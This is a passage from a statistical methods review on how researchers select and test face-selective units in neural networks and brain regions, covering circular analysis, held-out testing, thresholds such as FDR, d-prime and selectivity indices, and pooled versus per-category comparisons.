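The least visible leak comes from choices made after looking at the held-out results. A researcher may test candidates from ten layers and report the layer where held-out selectivity is strongest, or do the same with several thresholds or networks. If no layer has any preference and the ten tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be significant at 0.05. *Regimes* (2026) presents an automated loop that proposes changes to an AI system and uses held-out questions to decide which to keep. The paper cautions that using one held-out set for a chain of dependent decisions can raise the false-positive rate. To avoid this problem,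 a researcher can choose the layer on the selection set, or use one held-out set for the choice and another for the final measurement.

### Averaging the candidates or testing them one by one

Once they have clean held-out images, many researchers average the activations of all candidate units and test whether the average is higher for faces. Janini and Cichy did this, as did Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. The test is sensitive because averaging cancels much of the variation between images. But a few face-selective units can make the average higher for faces even when most of the candidates are not selective.

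Suppose there are 40 candidate units, of which 4 have a true d of 1.0 and 36 have no preference. Their average d is 0.1. If the units vary independently and on the same scale, a test of their average activation on 50 new faces and 50 new objects has an expected z of about 3.2, which is significant at 0.001. The researcher could then report that the face-selective units kept their preference on held-out images, although 90% of them have none. Unequal scales make this worse, because a unit with activations ten times as large counts ten times as much in a raw average.

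The alternative is to test each candidate separately and report the share that pass. Dalal and colleagues did this for networks that classify agricultural images. They looked for visual properties, such as particular textures, that were associated with strong activation in a unit, and tested each pairing of unit and property on held-out images. Of 48,013 pairs, 13,164 (27.4%) passed. A single average over all the pairs would not have revealed that most of them failed. The share that passed averaged 40.2% in middle layers and 12.0% in deep ones.

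However, failing a retest is weak evidence against a unit's selectivity if there are few held-out images. A unit that prefers faces with a true d of 0.3 passes a one-sided test at 0.05 on 50 faces and 50 objects only about 44% of the time. To raise the pass rate to 80%, the researcher would need about 140 held-out images per category.

The same pass rate can also have different explanations. If 44% of candidates pass, every candidate may have a weak preference (d = 0.3), or about 41% may have a strong preference while the rest have none and pass at the chance rate of 5%. A plot of every candidate's held-out d would help distinguish these cases, since the values would cluster around 0.3 in the first and form two groups in the second.

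Researchers sometimes keep only the units that pass the retest and then report their selectivity on the held-out set. This is circular again, because the held-out set was used to select the units. Units with a true d of 0.3 that pass the retest will have an average measured d of about 0.48 on those images. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the average for all candidates or by measuring the surviving units on a third set.

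### Selecting by one contrast and testing another

Splitting the data leaves less for each step, so researchers have looked for ways to use all of it in both selection and testing. One is to test a comparison that is statistically independent of the one used for selection, as in the earlier example of selecting units by their response to faces and objects together and then comparing their responses to each.

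The weights for the two comparisons in that example are (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are orthogonal, which means that multiplying them pair by pair and adding the products gives zero. Orthogonal weights are not enough, because unequal numbers of images upset the balance. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give a fuller condition, which for independent images with equal variance comes down to

a₁b₁/n₁ + a₂b₂/n₂ = 0

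where a₁ and a₂ are the selection weights, b₁ and b₂ are the test weights, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images. With 50 faces and 50 objects, the sum is zero. With 50 faces and 200 objects, it is 1/50 − 1/200 = 0.015, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 between the errors in the two comparisons. If a researcher selects units without any preference because their overall response is high at p < 0.001, they will show an average z of about 2 in favour of faces.

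Kriegeskorte and colleagues also reject selecting units with an omnibus F-test, which picks out units whose activation differs between conditions in any direction. The test removes units whose measured difference is small, so those that remain show large differences one way or the other. Too many of them will then pass a later t-test on the same data, even if none has a preference. The average preference over many units may still be near zero, because the F-test favours neither faces nor objects.

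Researchers can use independent comparisons to learn something new about face-selective units, such as whether they respond more to large images than to small ones, but not to measure how strongly the units prefer faces, because they used that preference to select the units.

### The 2006 exchange over separate localizers

Brain-imaging researchers have argued over the same choice. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) objected to running a separate scan to find a region before the main experiment. They saw a localizer as conditions removed from a factorial design, in which researchers test every combination of two or more factors, such as stimulus type (faces or objects) and task. They concluded that separate localizer scans can be unnecessary and can sometimes bias the results.

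Saxe and colleagues replied that a factorial design biases the estimate of whichever effect the researcher used to find the region. Their example was the parahippocampal place area, a brain region that responds to scenes. Epstein and Kanwisher had located it in one experiment and in another showed people furnished rooms, empty rooms and the furniture rearranged without a room. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, which suggested that the region responds to spatial layout. This comparison needed a new measurement for furnished rooms, because reusing the inflated response from the search could have made the response to empty rooms look weaker than it was.

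In their rejoinder, *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, Friston and Henson (2006) called the point about bias remarkable, because nobody would use the localizing effect to constrain a search for that same effect. They argued that the effects of interest are other effects, which are independent of the localizing one. They added that a separate localizer amounts to a split-half procedure, which is less efficient than analysing all the data in one model. They warned that a region's selectivity can depend on the task, so a localizer run with one task may find the wrong region for another.

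The two sides were partly defending different measurements. Friston and Henson are right that a balanced design allows valid tests of other effects without splitting the data. Saxe and colleagues are right that measuring the size of the localizing effect itself requires a split, and in neural networks researchers often report that size. The many circular analyses that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found three years later suggest that Friston and Henson were too confident about how researchers analyze data in practice.

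The argument about task matters little for a standard image classifier, which produces the same activation for a picture whatever else the researcher shows it. It matters more for language models, where a unit's activation for a word depends on the preceding text. Friston and Henson's objection to averaging applies to both. They pointed out that an average represents a region fairly only if the whole region responds in the same way. Averaging over the 40 candidates, of which 4 are selective, has the same problem.

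### Shuffling the labels

Researchers can also measure how much selectivity the search would find by chance. They shuffle the labels "face" and "object" among the images, then repeat the entire procedure, including the search, the threshold and the final measurement. They do this about a thousand times and compare the real result with the distribution of shuffled results. If the shuffled searches also find about 40 units with an average d of 0.67, a real search with that result is no evidence of face selectivity.

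This method keeps the correlations between units intact, because each shuffle relabels an image for all the units at once. Robbani used a version of it to account for picking the best of 1,024 heads. When the groups were shuffled, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was roughly 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the type of group. The real maximum was higher for all six types, although the evidence was weaker for race and religion (p = 0.0155).

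Shuffling the labels can show that an effect exists, but it does not correct the inflated size of the effect in the real data. It also cannot rule out set-specific cues. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to brightness as well as to activation, so a unit that responds to brightness will look far more selective in the real data than in the shuffled data. Near-duplicates also distort the test unless the researcher shuffles them as a group.

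As a related check, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend running the full analysis on random data. If it finds an effect there, something is wrong with the analysis. They caution that finding no effect does not prove the analysis sound, since some biases appear only when the data contain real effects.

### Correcting for the selection mathematically

Conditional selective inference takes the selection into account in the test itself. An ordinary test asks how often a unit without a preference would have such a high score. The conditional test considers only units that passed the search, and asks how often one of those would score so high. For a cutoff c and an observed score z, the one-sided p-value is

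p = (1 − Φ(z)) / (1 − Φ(c))

With a cutoff of 3.09, a unit with z = 3.37 has an ordinary p-value of 0.0004, but its p-value conditional on passing the cutoff is 0.38. A typical false positive would score about as high. A unit with z = 5 has a conditional p-value of about 0.0003, which is still strong evidence.

The method uses every image, but it gives very little information about the size of the preference for units near the cutoff. For the unit with z = 3.37 (a d of 0.67), the ordinary 95% confidence interval for d runs from 0.28 to 1.07, while the conditional interval runs from about −2.0 to 1.0. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that such intervals can be infinitely wide on average. They also note that the researcher must state the selection rule exactly, and that each new kind of rule can need its own derivation. The method therefore can't be used if someone chose units partly by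 looking through plots.

Data thinning divides each measurement instead of the images. To split a unit's observed difference D in half, the researcher draws a random number r from a bell curve with mean zero and variance s²/4, where s is the standard error of D. They use D/2 + r to select units and D/2 − r to measure them, doubling both to restore the scale. If D follows a bell curve and s is correct, the two parts are independent. *Data fission* (2021) develops a broader family of such methods. In some of them, the parts are dependent, but the researcher can work out the distribution of one given the other.

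For selective units, thinning has little advantage over a split. With 50 images per category, each part is exactly as noisy as a measurement from 25 images. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (2024) gives the general rule that when the two parts are independent, their information adds up to the information in the original data. Thinning also requires the right value of s. A researcher who estimated s by showing the same images repeatedly to a deterministic network would get zero, which would make the two parts identical.

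Thinning is more useful when there is only one observation per candidate, because sample splitting is then impossible, as Neufeld and colleagues point out. For example, a researcher might have a published table with one score for each unit but be unable to run the network.

Another method, data carving, selects units on part of the data, then measures them on all of it and corrects for the selection. Neufeld and colleagues report that carving is strictly more powerful than splitting but that ready-made software is scarce. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* proves that splitting is in general inadmissible for controlling the chance of any false positive, which means that some other method does at least as well in every case and better in some.

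### What splitting costs when images are cheap

These criticisms of splitting depend on the amount of data being fixed. With 100 images per category, a unit with a true d of 0.6 has an 88% chance of passing the search if the researcher uses all of them, but only a 46% chance if the researcher sets half aside. In a brain-imaging study, where more data means more hours of scanning, this loss of power is a good reason to consider cross-validation or carving.

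A researcher with access to a network can usually use all 100 images for the search and collect more for the test. With 500 new photographs per category, the standard error of a unit's held-out d falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. The network can process them in seconds or minutes, so the more complicated methods save very little.

Some stimuli still take a lot of work to make, such as a small set of pictures matched by hand for size and brightness, or pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar. Cross-validation makes good use of such sets. An independent second set also takes work, because someone has to decide which cues the original might contain and find pictures without them. But that work is usually more useful than collecting another thousand photographs from the same studio and kitchens, which would only give a more precise measurement of the brightness unit's preference.

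## How the threshold changes which units are found

A held-out test measures only the candidate units, which are those that score above a chosen threshold for selectivity. A researcher can set the threshold to fix the risk of false positives, the size of the preference or the number of units, but only one of these at a time.

### Thresholds on the p-value

An uncorrected cutoff such as p < 0.05 sets the risk of a false positive for each unit. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by the number of units to limit the risk of any false positive in the whole search. In one example from *HDS2 FDR*, a set of University of Helsinki course notes, a search with this correction finds only 27 of 100 real effects.

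Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR as a compromise. It is an average over many draws of images, and a draw in which no unit passes counts as zero. To keep the FDR at or below a chosen rate q, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the limit k × q/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit.
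4. Declare that unit selective, along with every unit that has a smaller p-value.

With ten units and q = 0.05, the limits rise in steps of 0.005:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7–10 | 0.13 to 0.88 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

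The largest k whose p-value is within its limit is 5, so the first five units count as selective, including the fourth, even though its p-value is above its own limit. An uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 would have given six units, and a Bonferroni correction would have given two.

If no unit in the layer has a preference, every unit that passes is a false positive. As Benjamini and Hochberg note, the false discovery rate (FDR) then equals the chance of at least one false positive. A search that controls the FDR at q = 0.05 would therefore find no units in at least 95% of draws. In the remaining draws it could find many, because units that share a filter tend to pass together.

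Whether a unit passes also depends on the other units in its layer. In a layer of 40,000 units where 40 pass, the cutoff is p = 0.00005. In another layer of the same size where 10,000 pass, it is 0.0125. A unit with p = 0.001 would therefore count as selective in the second layer but not in the first. A researcher who compares the number of selective units in two layers at the same FDR is using a different p cutoff for each.

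### How the number of images changes a cutoff on t

Some researchers set a cutoff on t directly. Dipani and Ratan Murty required t > 7, but lowered the cutoff to t > 3 for untrained networks because several of those networks had no units above 7. They describe the cutoff as a rule for choosing a population of units, not as a test of each unit.

A cutoff on t corresponds to a different effect size for each number of images. With n images in each category,

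d = t × √(2/n)

Dipani and Ratan Murty used 288 images for most categories, so t = 7 corresponds to a measured d of 0.58 and t = 3 to 0.25. Other numbers of images give very different values:

| Images per category | d at t = 3 | d at t = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 288 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

With 5,000 images per category, a unit can pass t > 3 even if a random face produces a higher activation than a random object only 52% of the time. Its preference is probably real, but few people would call it face-selective. A cutoff on p has the same problem, because for a given number of images each t corresponds to one p-value. At 288 images per category, Dipani and Ratan Murty give p = 0.0028 for t = 3 and about 7 × 10⁻¹² for t = 7.

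The effect size needed to reach the threshold also changes when the two groups being compared have different numbers of images. The localizer that Dipani and Ratan Murty used has 144 scrambled pictures, so comparing faces with them requires a d of 0.71 to reach t = 7. *TopoNets* (2025), a study of vision and language models whose units have a brain-like layout, calculates t by comparing the target category with the other categories together. If that comparison included all 1,296 non-face pictures in the same localizer, a d of 0.46 would be enough.

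### Thresholds on d-prime

To fix the size of the preference, a researcher can set the cutoff on d-prime:

d′ = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

This is the measured version of the effect size d.

The false-positive rate of a fixed d′ cutoff depends on the number of images, because d′ does not account for that number. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, a study of face cells in macaques, keeps cells with d′ of at least 0.2. If a researcher applied that cutoff to network units, about 16% of units without a preference would pass with 50 images per category, and about 0.8% would pass with 288. The macaque study also calculates d′ for each millisecond and takes the highest 20-millisecond average in a set period. The highest of several noisy values tends to be too high, so even a cell without a preference will usually have a peak above zero.

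### The face selectivity index

Many studies of face cells, and some of networks, use a ratio of average responses:

FSI = (F − N) / (F + N)

Here F is the average response to faces and N the average response to non-faces. If F is twice N, the index is (2N − N)/(2N + N) = 1/3, so Raman and Hosoya's two-to-one rule was a cutoff of 1/3.

The index does not account for how much a unit's activation varies. A unit that averages 10 for faces and 9 for objects has an index of only 0.05. But if its standard deviation is 0.5, its d′ is 2, and a random face will produce a higher activation than a random object 92% of the time.

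The opposite error affects units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit responds to only three of 50 faces and one of 50 objects, with equal strength each time. Its index is 0.5, well above the cutoff, but its t is about 1. With 50 images per category, a unit with no preference that responds to a random 4% of pictures, always with the same strength, has about a 21% chance of passing the index cutoff.

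Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, used the same ratio to compare each unit's best category with all the others. In the second-to-last layer of AlexNet, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they examined scored above 0.9, which means their average response to the best category was at least 19 times their average response to the others. One unit in the layer before that scored 0.92 for monarch butterflies. It did not activate for about 83% of the images, so its average for other categories was very low. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were monarchs, but these were only about 5% of the 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs produced no activation.

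Gale and colleagues conclude that the index gives misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. They add that at the unit's best threshold for detecting monarchs, over 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. That figure makes the unit look like a worse detector than it is, because monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the 721,536 images. Even a good detector would let through more images of other things than there are monarchs.

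The index also depends on where zero is. A unit that averages 0.9 for faces and 0.6 for objects has an index of 0.2. If its activation for a blank image is 0.4 and the researcher subtracts this baseline, the averages become 0.5 and 0.2, the index rises to 0.43, and the unit now passes the threshold. Subtracting a constant does not change t or d′.

Negative averages cause worse errors. An average can be negative when a researcher subtracts a baseline, records activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, or studies a network that keeps negative values.

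| F | N | Index | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 9 | Outside the range from −1 to 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.5 | −9 | Negative, though the unit prefers faces |
| −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | Passes, though the unit prefers objects |

Raman and Hosoya set the index to 1 when only the object average was negative and to −1 when only the face average was negative. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* describes the same fix for recordings from monkeys. This fix keeps the index in range when the signs differ, but it gives a perfect score to a unit with a face average of 0.01 and an object average of −0.01. It also doesn't cover the last row of the table, where both averages are negative. *Low and high frequency intracranial neural signals match in the human associative cortex* uses a related ratio for recordings from human brains, and averages the responses across electrodes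 before computing it to avoid very small denominators. That method works for describing a region but can't be used to choose individual units.

### Top-k selection

In top-k selection, a researcher ranks the units by some score and keeps a fixed number or percentage from the top. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), a study of language models, ranks units by t and takes the top k%, along with the bottom k% and a random k% for comparison. Many studies of language models use the top 1%.

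Selecting a fixed top percentage of units always returns some, even from a layer that has no selective ones. If a layer has 40,000 units, none with a preference, and each category has 50 images, the top 1% will contain 400 units with an average measured d of about 0.53. On new images, the expected average for those units is zero. If 20% of a layer's units are selective, the top 1% leaves out at least 95% of the selective units.

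Choosing a fixed number of units is useful for ablation, since a researcher comparing two groups usually wants to remove equally many units from each. But units chosen this way may not be selective, so a paper that uses top-k selection should report the lowest score among the units it kept. If the lowest score in the top 1% is t = 2.3, about 1% of units without a preference would score at least that high by chance.

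### Four criteria on the same network

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, tested how much the choice of criterion matters in practice. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network, in a version trained both to recognize faces and to categorize objects. They chose it because it has filters whose removal specifically impairs face recognition. They showed it images from an fMRI localizer, recorded five of its convolutional layers and applied four criteria:

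- a face selectivity index above 0.3 (a ratio of about 1.86 to 1, slightly looser than 2 to 1)
- d′ above 0.65
- a rank-sum test of faces against all other classes, at p < 0.001
- t-tests of faces against several other categories, all of which a unit had to pass at an FDR of 0.05

Up to 20% of the units in a layer met the index criterion, while no more than 3% met any of the other three. Only the index showed a clear increase in face selectivity in deeper layers, so a researcher's conclusion about where face selectivity develops could depend on which criterion they use.

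The result does not show that the index is always looser. The four criteria differ in their cutoffs and comparisons as well as their formulas, and a higher cutoff on the index would have lowered the 20% figure. Rarely active units may also have contributed to that figure, because Lado and Dobs recorded activations after the network had replaced negative values with zero.

Combining the units that share a filter into one value per image changed the order. Up to 35% of filters then passed the d′ criterion, the most for any of the four criteria. The combined value was the average activation, the maximum or the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and the average consistently gave the fewest selective filters.

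The change probably occurs because combining many positions reduces the variation between images. In the last convolutional layer of a standard VGG-16, each filter has 196 units. If each unit had a d′ of 0.25 and every pair had a correlation of 0.1, the average of all 196 would have a d′ of about 0.77, so the filter would pass the cutoff of 0.65 even though none of its units did. Its index would barely change, because averaging over positions roughly preserves the ratio of the mean responses. A percentage of selective "units" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies whether it counts positions or filters.

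Lado and Dobs also ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by the effect of ablating them, and compared this ranking with the ones from the four criteria. They treat the index as the best match, with a correlation of −0.29, so the minus sign probably reflects the direction of the ranks. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank. The other three criteria gave rankings similar to one another but unlike those from ablation and the index. Ablation rank is also an imperfect measure of a filter's importance, since other filters can sometimes make up for its loss.

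Finally, Lado and Dobs took 96 filters chosen by each criterion and trained a classifier on their activations to tell 100 people apart. Accuracy was about the same for every criterion. The criteria may find equally useful filters, or information about identity may be so widespread that most groups of 96 filters would work as well. A comparison with 96 random filters would help to distinguish these explanations, but Lado and Dobs do not describe one.

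In a second network with the same two tasks, the criteria agreed more closely after training than before, from the seventh convolutional layer onward. The units a researcher finds may therefore depend even more on the criterion in untrained networks.

### Why a stricter threshold does not remove the bias

Raising the threshold removes false positives, but it also increases the bias in same-data measurements, as the earlier example of a corrected cutoff showed. In a layer with both selective and unselective units, the two effects combine. Suppose 4,000 of a layer's 40,000 units prefer faces with a true d of 0.6, and the other 36,000 have no preference. With 50 images per category and one-sided tests, the expected results are as follows:

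| Criterion | Units that pass | Share that are false positives | Average d on the selection set | Average d on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, uncorrected | 5,450 | 33% | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| FDR of 0.05 | 2,540 | 4.5% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| p < 0.001, uncorrected | 1,890 | 2% | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Top 1% | 400 | under 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Bonferroni at 0.05 | 175 | under 0.1% | 1.02 | 0.60 |

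The loosest cutoff gives an average of 0.56, close to the selective units' true 0.6, but only because the false positives happen to lower the average by about as much as selection raises it. On new images the average is 0.40, because a third of the units that pass the cutoff have no preference.

In the supplement to their paper, Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain why new data are needed even after a strict correction. A corrected search can confirm that an effect exists somewhere, but the exact set of voxels it selects is a new and more specific hypothesis.

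Frostig and Benjamini (2025), in *Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals*, offer an alternative to the conditional intervals described earlier for results that have passed a threshold. Their interval extends further towards zero than an ordinary one and is centred on an estimate smaller than the observed value. Suppose 40 of 40,000 units pass a two-sided search at an FDR of 0.05, with 50 images per category. A unit that only just passes has a measured d of about 0.81. An ordinary 95% interval would run from 0.42 to 1.20, while their interval would run from about 0 to 1.20, with its centre near 0.60.

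### What to report when varying the threshold

Since no threshold is right for every purpose, researchers often repeat an analysis at several. Reporting only that selectivity rose as the threshold became stricter is the least informative way to do this, because selectivity measured on the selection set rises even if no unit has a preference. In the layer of 40,000 such units, the average d would rise from 0.35 for the top 10% to 0.67 for the top 0.1%.

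For each threshold, a paper should report the number of units that passed and their average d on held-out images, with a confidence interval. It should report the same figures for a control, such as a search with shuffled labels. It should also give the number of images, so that readers can convert a cutoff on t or p into an effect size. Finally, it should state whether the researcher chose the main threshold before seeing the held-out results.

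The size of the effect at each threshold matters as much as its significance. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the units that contribute most to each of several tasks, and measures the overlap between two tasks as the share of units on either list that are on both. With the top 0.1% of units in six models, the overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The difference was significant at p < 0.0001 at all four thresholds tested, but the ratio of same-domain to different-domain overlap fell from 5.4 with the top 0.05% of units to 1.4 with the top 5%.

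The paper attributes this fall to weaker, less specialized units that enter the lists as the threshold loosens. Part of the fall may also occur because longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists of 0.05% of the units have an expected overlap of about 0.03%, compared with 2.6% for two lists of 5%. The p-values alone don't show that the separation between domains is strong among the top units and slight in the longer lists.

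Dipani and Ratan Murty claim that selective units in networks respond differently from selective regions in the brain. To test whether this difference arose because their cutoff let in too many weakly selective units, they raised and lowered the cutoffs for both units and voxels. At every setting, the brain regions of different people correlated more strongly with one another than with the units. The smallest median gap between the two correlations across all thresholds was 0.41 for faces, 0.56 for bodies and 0.69 for scenes.

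## One pooled comparison or a test against every other category

When a localizer has more than two categories, the researcher has to decide what to compare faces with, as well as how high a unit must score. A pooled contrast tests faces against all the other categories as one group. A test against every category compares faces with bodies, then with scenes, and so on, and keeps only the units that pass every comparison. Dipani and Ratan Murty, who test against every category, note that fMRI studies typically compare faces with non-faces as a group.

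### A unit that responds equally to faces and bodies

Suppose a localizer has 288 images in each of five categories (faces, bodies, scenes, objects and characters), and a unit's activations have a standard deviation of 1 within each category. The unit averages 1 for faces, 1 for bodies and 0 for everything else. Its average over the 1,152 non-face images is therefore 0.25. Their standard deviation is about 1.09, slightly above 1 because bodies differ from the rest. The pooled contrast gives

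t = (1 − 0.25) / √(1²/288 + 1.09²/1152) ≈ 11.2

The pooled contrast for faces gives a t of 11.2, far above even the cutoff of t > 7. But the expected t for faces against bodies is 0, because the two averages are the same. A pooled contrast for bodies would also give 11.2, so the unit would be listed as both face-selective and body-selective.

The table shows the same calculation for other units. The first five columns are the unit's true average activations.

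| Faces | Bodies | Scenes | Objects | Characters | Expected t, pooled | Lowest expected t against one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | −4.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |

The unit that averages 1.2 for bodies prefers them to faces, yet it would probably pass a pooled contrast at t > 7 and be labeled face-selective. The unit in the last row responds equally to everything except characters, and its pooled t of 3.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0002. The drawback of the stricter rule, a test against every category at t > 7, is that it would usually reject the unit that averages 0.5 for every non-face category, even though that unit does prefer faces.

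A pooled result also depends on the mix of images. The face-and-body unit would have an expected t of about 14 if bodies made up 5% of the 1,152 non-face images, and about 7.4 if they made up half. Adding 144 scrambled pictures that barely activate the unit would raise t from 11.2 to about 11.8, although they provide no information about its responses to faces or bodies. With a test against every category, adding another category can remove units from the list but cannot add any.

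### Why the largest p-value decides

Statisticians call the requirement to pass every test an intersection–union test. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, set out how it differs from a union–intersection test, which is significant if any of the separate tests is. The difference lies in the null hypothesis:

| Test | Null hypothesis for a face-selective unit | The unit passes if |
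|---|---|---|
| Union–intersection | Faces beat none of the other categories | The smallest p-value is below the cutoff |
| Intersection–union | There is at least one category that faces do not beat | The largest p-value is below the cutoff |

A researcher can test faces against four or even 200 categories at 0.05 without correcting for the number of comparisons, because a unit has to pass every test to count as face-selective. If a unit responds equally to faces and bodies, it can only be a false positive by passing the test against bodies, which happens at most 5% of the time. Running more tests usually increases the chance of a false positive, but here the other tests can only rule the unit out.

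The error rate reaches 5% when one category ties with faces and the unit clearly responds less to all the others. Winkler and colleagues point out that the test becomes more conservative when more of the null hypotheses are true. With one-sided tests at 0.05, a unit that responds equally to faces, bodies and objects, and much less to the rest, has about a 1.2% chance of passing. A unit with no preference among the five categories has about a 0.26% chance of passing all four tests, compared with about a 14% chance of passing at least one. The four tests are not independent, because they all use the same average for faces. If they were, the chance of passing them all would be about six in a million.

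The test also misses more real preferences when several categories are close behind faces. With 50 images per category and a cutoff of p < 0.001, a unit that prefers faces to bodies with a true d of 0.6, and to the other categories by much more, passes about 46% of the time. If d is 0.6 for all four categories, the unit passes only about 17% of the time, because an unlucky sample of images in any one category can exclude it. A pooled contrast would detect this unit about 76% of the time.

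Researchers still have to correct for the number of units, which Winkler and colleagues treat as a separate problem from the number of tests on each unit. In a layer of 40,000 units with no preference, about 100 would pass all four comparisons by chance at the 0.05 level. If all 40,000 responded equally to faces and bodies and much less to everything else, about 2,000 would pass.

### The dispute over conjunctions in brain imaging

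Brain-imaging researchers argued over the same distinction when they looked for conjunctions, where a region responds in one task and also in another. Two versions of SPM, a widely used analysis program, took the lowest test statistic across the tasks and compared it with the value expected if no task had an effect. In *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) objected that a significant result then shows only that at least one task has an effect. They surveyed published studies and found that researchers very often misread such results as evidence of an effect in every task.

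The two interpretations require very different evidence. If the largest p-value in four independent tests is P, the SPM method gives a p-value of P⁴ for "at least one effect". A voxel could therefore pass at 0.05 with a p-value of 0.47 in every test, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.049. In a search for face-selective units, the comparisons share the same faces, so the error would be larger, and about 18% of units with no preference would pass.

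Nichols and colleagues showed that, to claim that all the effects are present, a researcher needs each one to be significant at the usual threshold. This means thresholding each brain map separately and keeping the voxels that survive in all of them. The tests need not be independent, so the method is valid for comparisons that share a condition, such as faces against bodies and faces against scenes.

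Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), in *Conjunction revisited*, accepted that the SPM test did not control false positives for a claim about all the effects. But they called the alternative very conservative and said that researchers generally don't need to show every effect. They thought evidence of one effect was enough if all the comparisons test for the same thing. Otherwise, they proposed testing for more than u effects, where u is the number of comparisons that share some uninteresting effect.

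For face-selective units, their proposal can amount to the strict rule. A preference for living things could explain why a unit responds more to faces than to scenes, objects and characters, so u is 3. More than three of the four comparisons must then be significant, which means all of them, including faces against bodies. If the comparisons all test for the same thing, such as faces against objects in several photo collections, one significant result is weak evidence of a general preference, because a cue specific to one collection could produce it.

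Partial conjunction testing developed from the idea of requiring only some of the effects. *Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging* (Dey, Vesely and Dickhaus, 2025) uses it to estimate, for each voxel, the smallest number of people in whom it is active. To test for at least γ of s effects, one version sorts the s p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the γ-th by s − γ + 1. If a unit's four p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.60, the p-value for at least three effects is 2 × 0.012 = 0.024, while the p-value for all four is 0.60.

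A researcher could therefore report that this unit prefers faces to at least three of the four categories. But the count does not show which category is the exception, and what the unit might be doing depends greatly on whether it is bodies or scrambled pictures. Dey and colleagues add that standard partial conjunction tests can be too conservative when few effects exist. They compare methods that reduce this problem by first filtering out unpromising voxels.

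### Variants of the rule

The simplest way to test against every category is to use the same cutoff for each comparison, as Dipani and Ratan Murty did with t > 7. Prince and colleagues also tried a version of the two-to-one rule in which a unit's average response to faces had to be at least twice its average response to each other category. This rule was stricter than their t-tests in some layers and looser in others, but the units selected by the two methods had very similar average responses to a new set of images.

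For their main analysis, Prince and colleagues controlled the FDR separately within each comparison and kept the units that survived all of them. The final list can then contain a much higher proportion of false positives than the chosen rate. Bogomolov and Heller (2015), in *Assessing replicability of findings across two studies of multiple features*, give an extreme example for two independent studies that also applies to two comparisons in a network. Suppose half of a layer's 40,000 units strongly prefer faces to bodies but respond equally to faces and scenes, while the other half strongly prefer faces to scenes but respond equally to faces and bodies. At an FDR of 0.05, each comparison correctly identifies the 20,000 units with a real preference and wrongly includes about 510 others. Nearly all of those 510 also pass the second comparison, where their preference is real, so about 1,000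 units survive both comparisons, and all of them are false positives.

Real layers are unlikely to be so extreme, but many units have mixed preferences. A safer method is to take each unit's largest p-value across the comparisons and apply the FDR procedure once to those values. Bogomolov and Heller caution that this may find few units when most have no preference. They also note that intersecting the lists is not a problem with a Bonferroni correction, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the intersection below the chosen level.

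Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Selectively Deprived*, averaged each filter's activation over all positions and kept the filters whose average was highest for faces among 205 categories. They then tested faces only against the category with the second-highest average, instead of against all 204 other categories. This usually gives nearly the same result, although a category with a slightly lower average and more variable activations could have a larger p-value.

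With so many categories, the runner-up will often rank second partly because the images sampled for it happened to produce high responses. Suppose a filter prefers faces to all 204 other categories with a true d of 0.6, and there are 80 images per category. The highest of the 204 measured averages would be about 0.3 standard deviations too high, so the measured lead of faces over the runner-up would be only about half the true lead. The method is therefore strict, and a filter that passes is likely to respond substantially more to faces than to most of the other categories.

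Xu et al. and Mehrer et al. used the rank-sum test instead of a t-test, but this does not solve the problem with pooling. A pooled rank-sum test would still give a z of about 10 for the unit that responds equally to faces and bodies.

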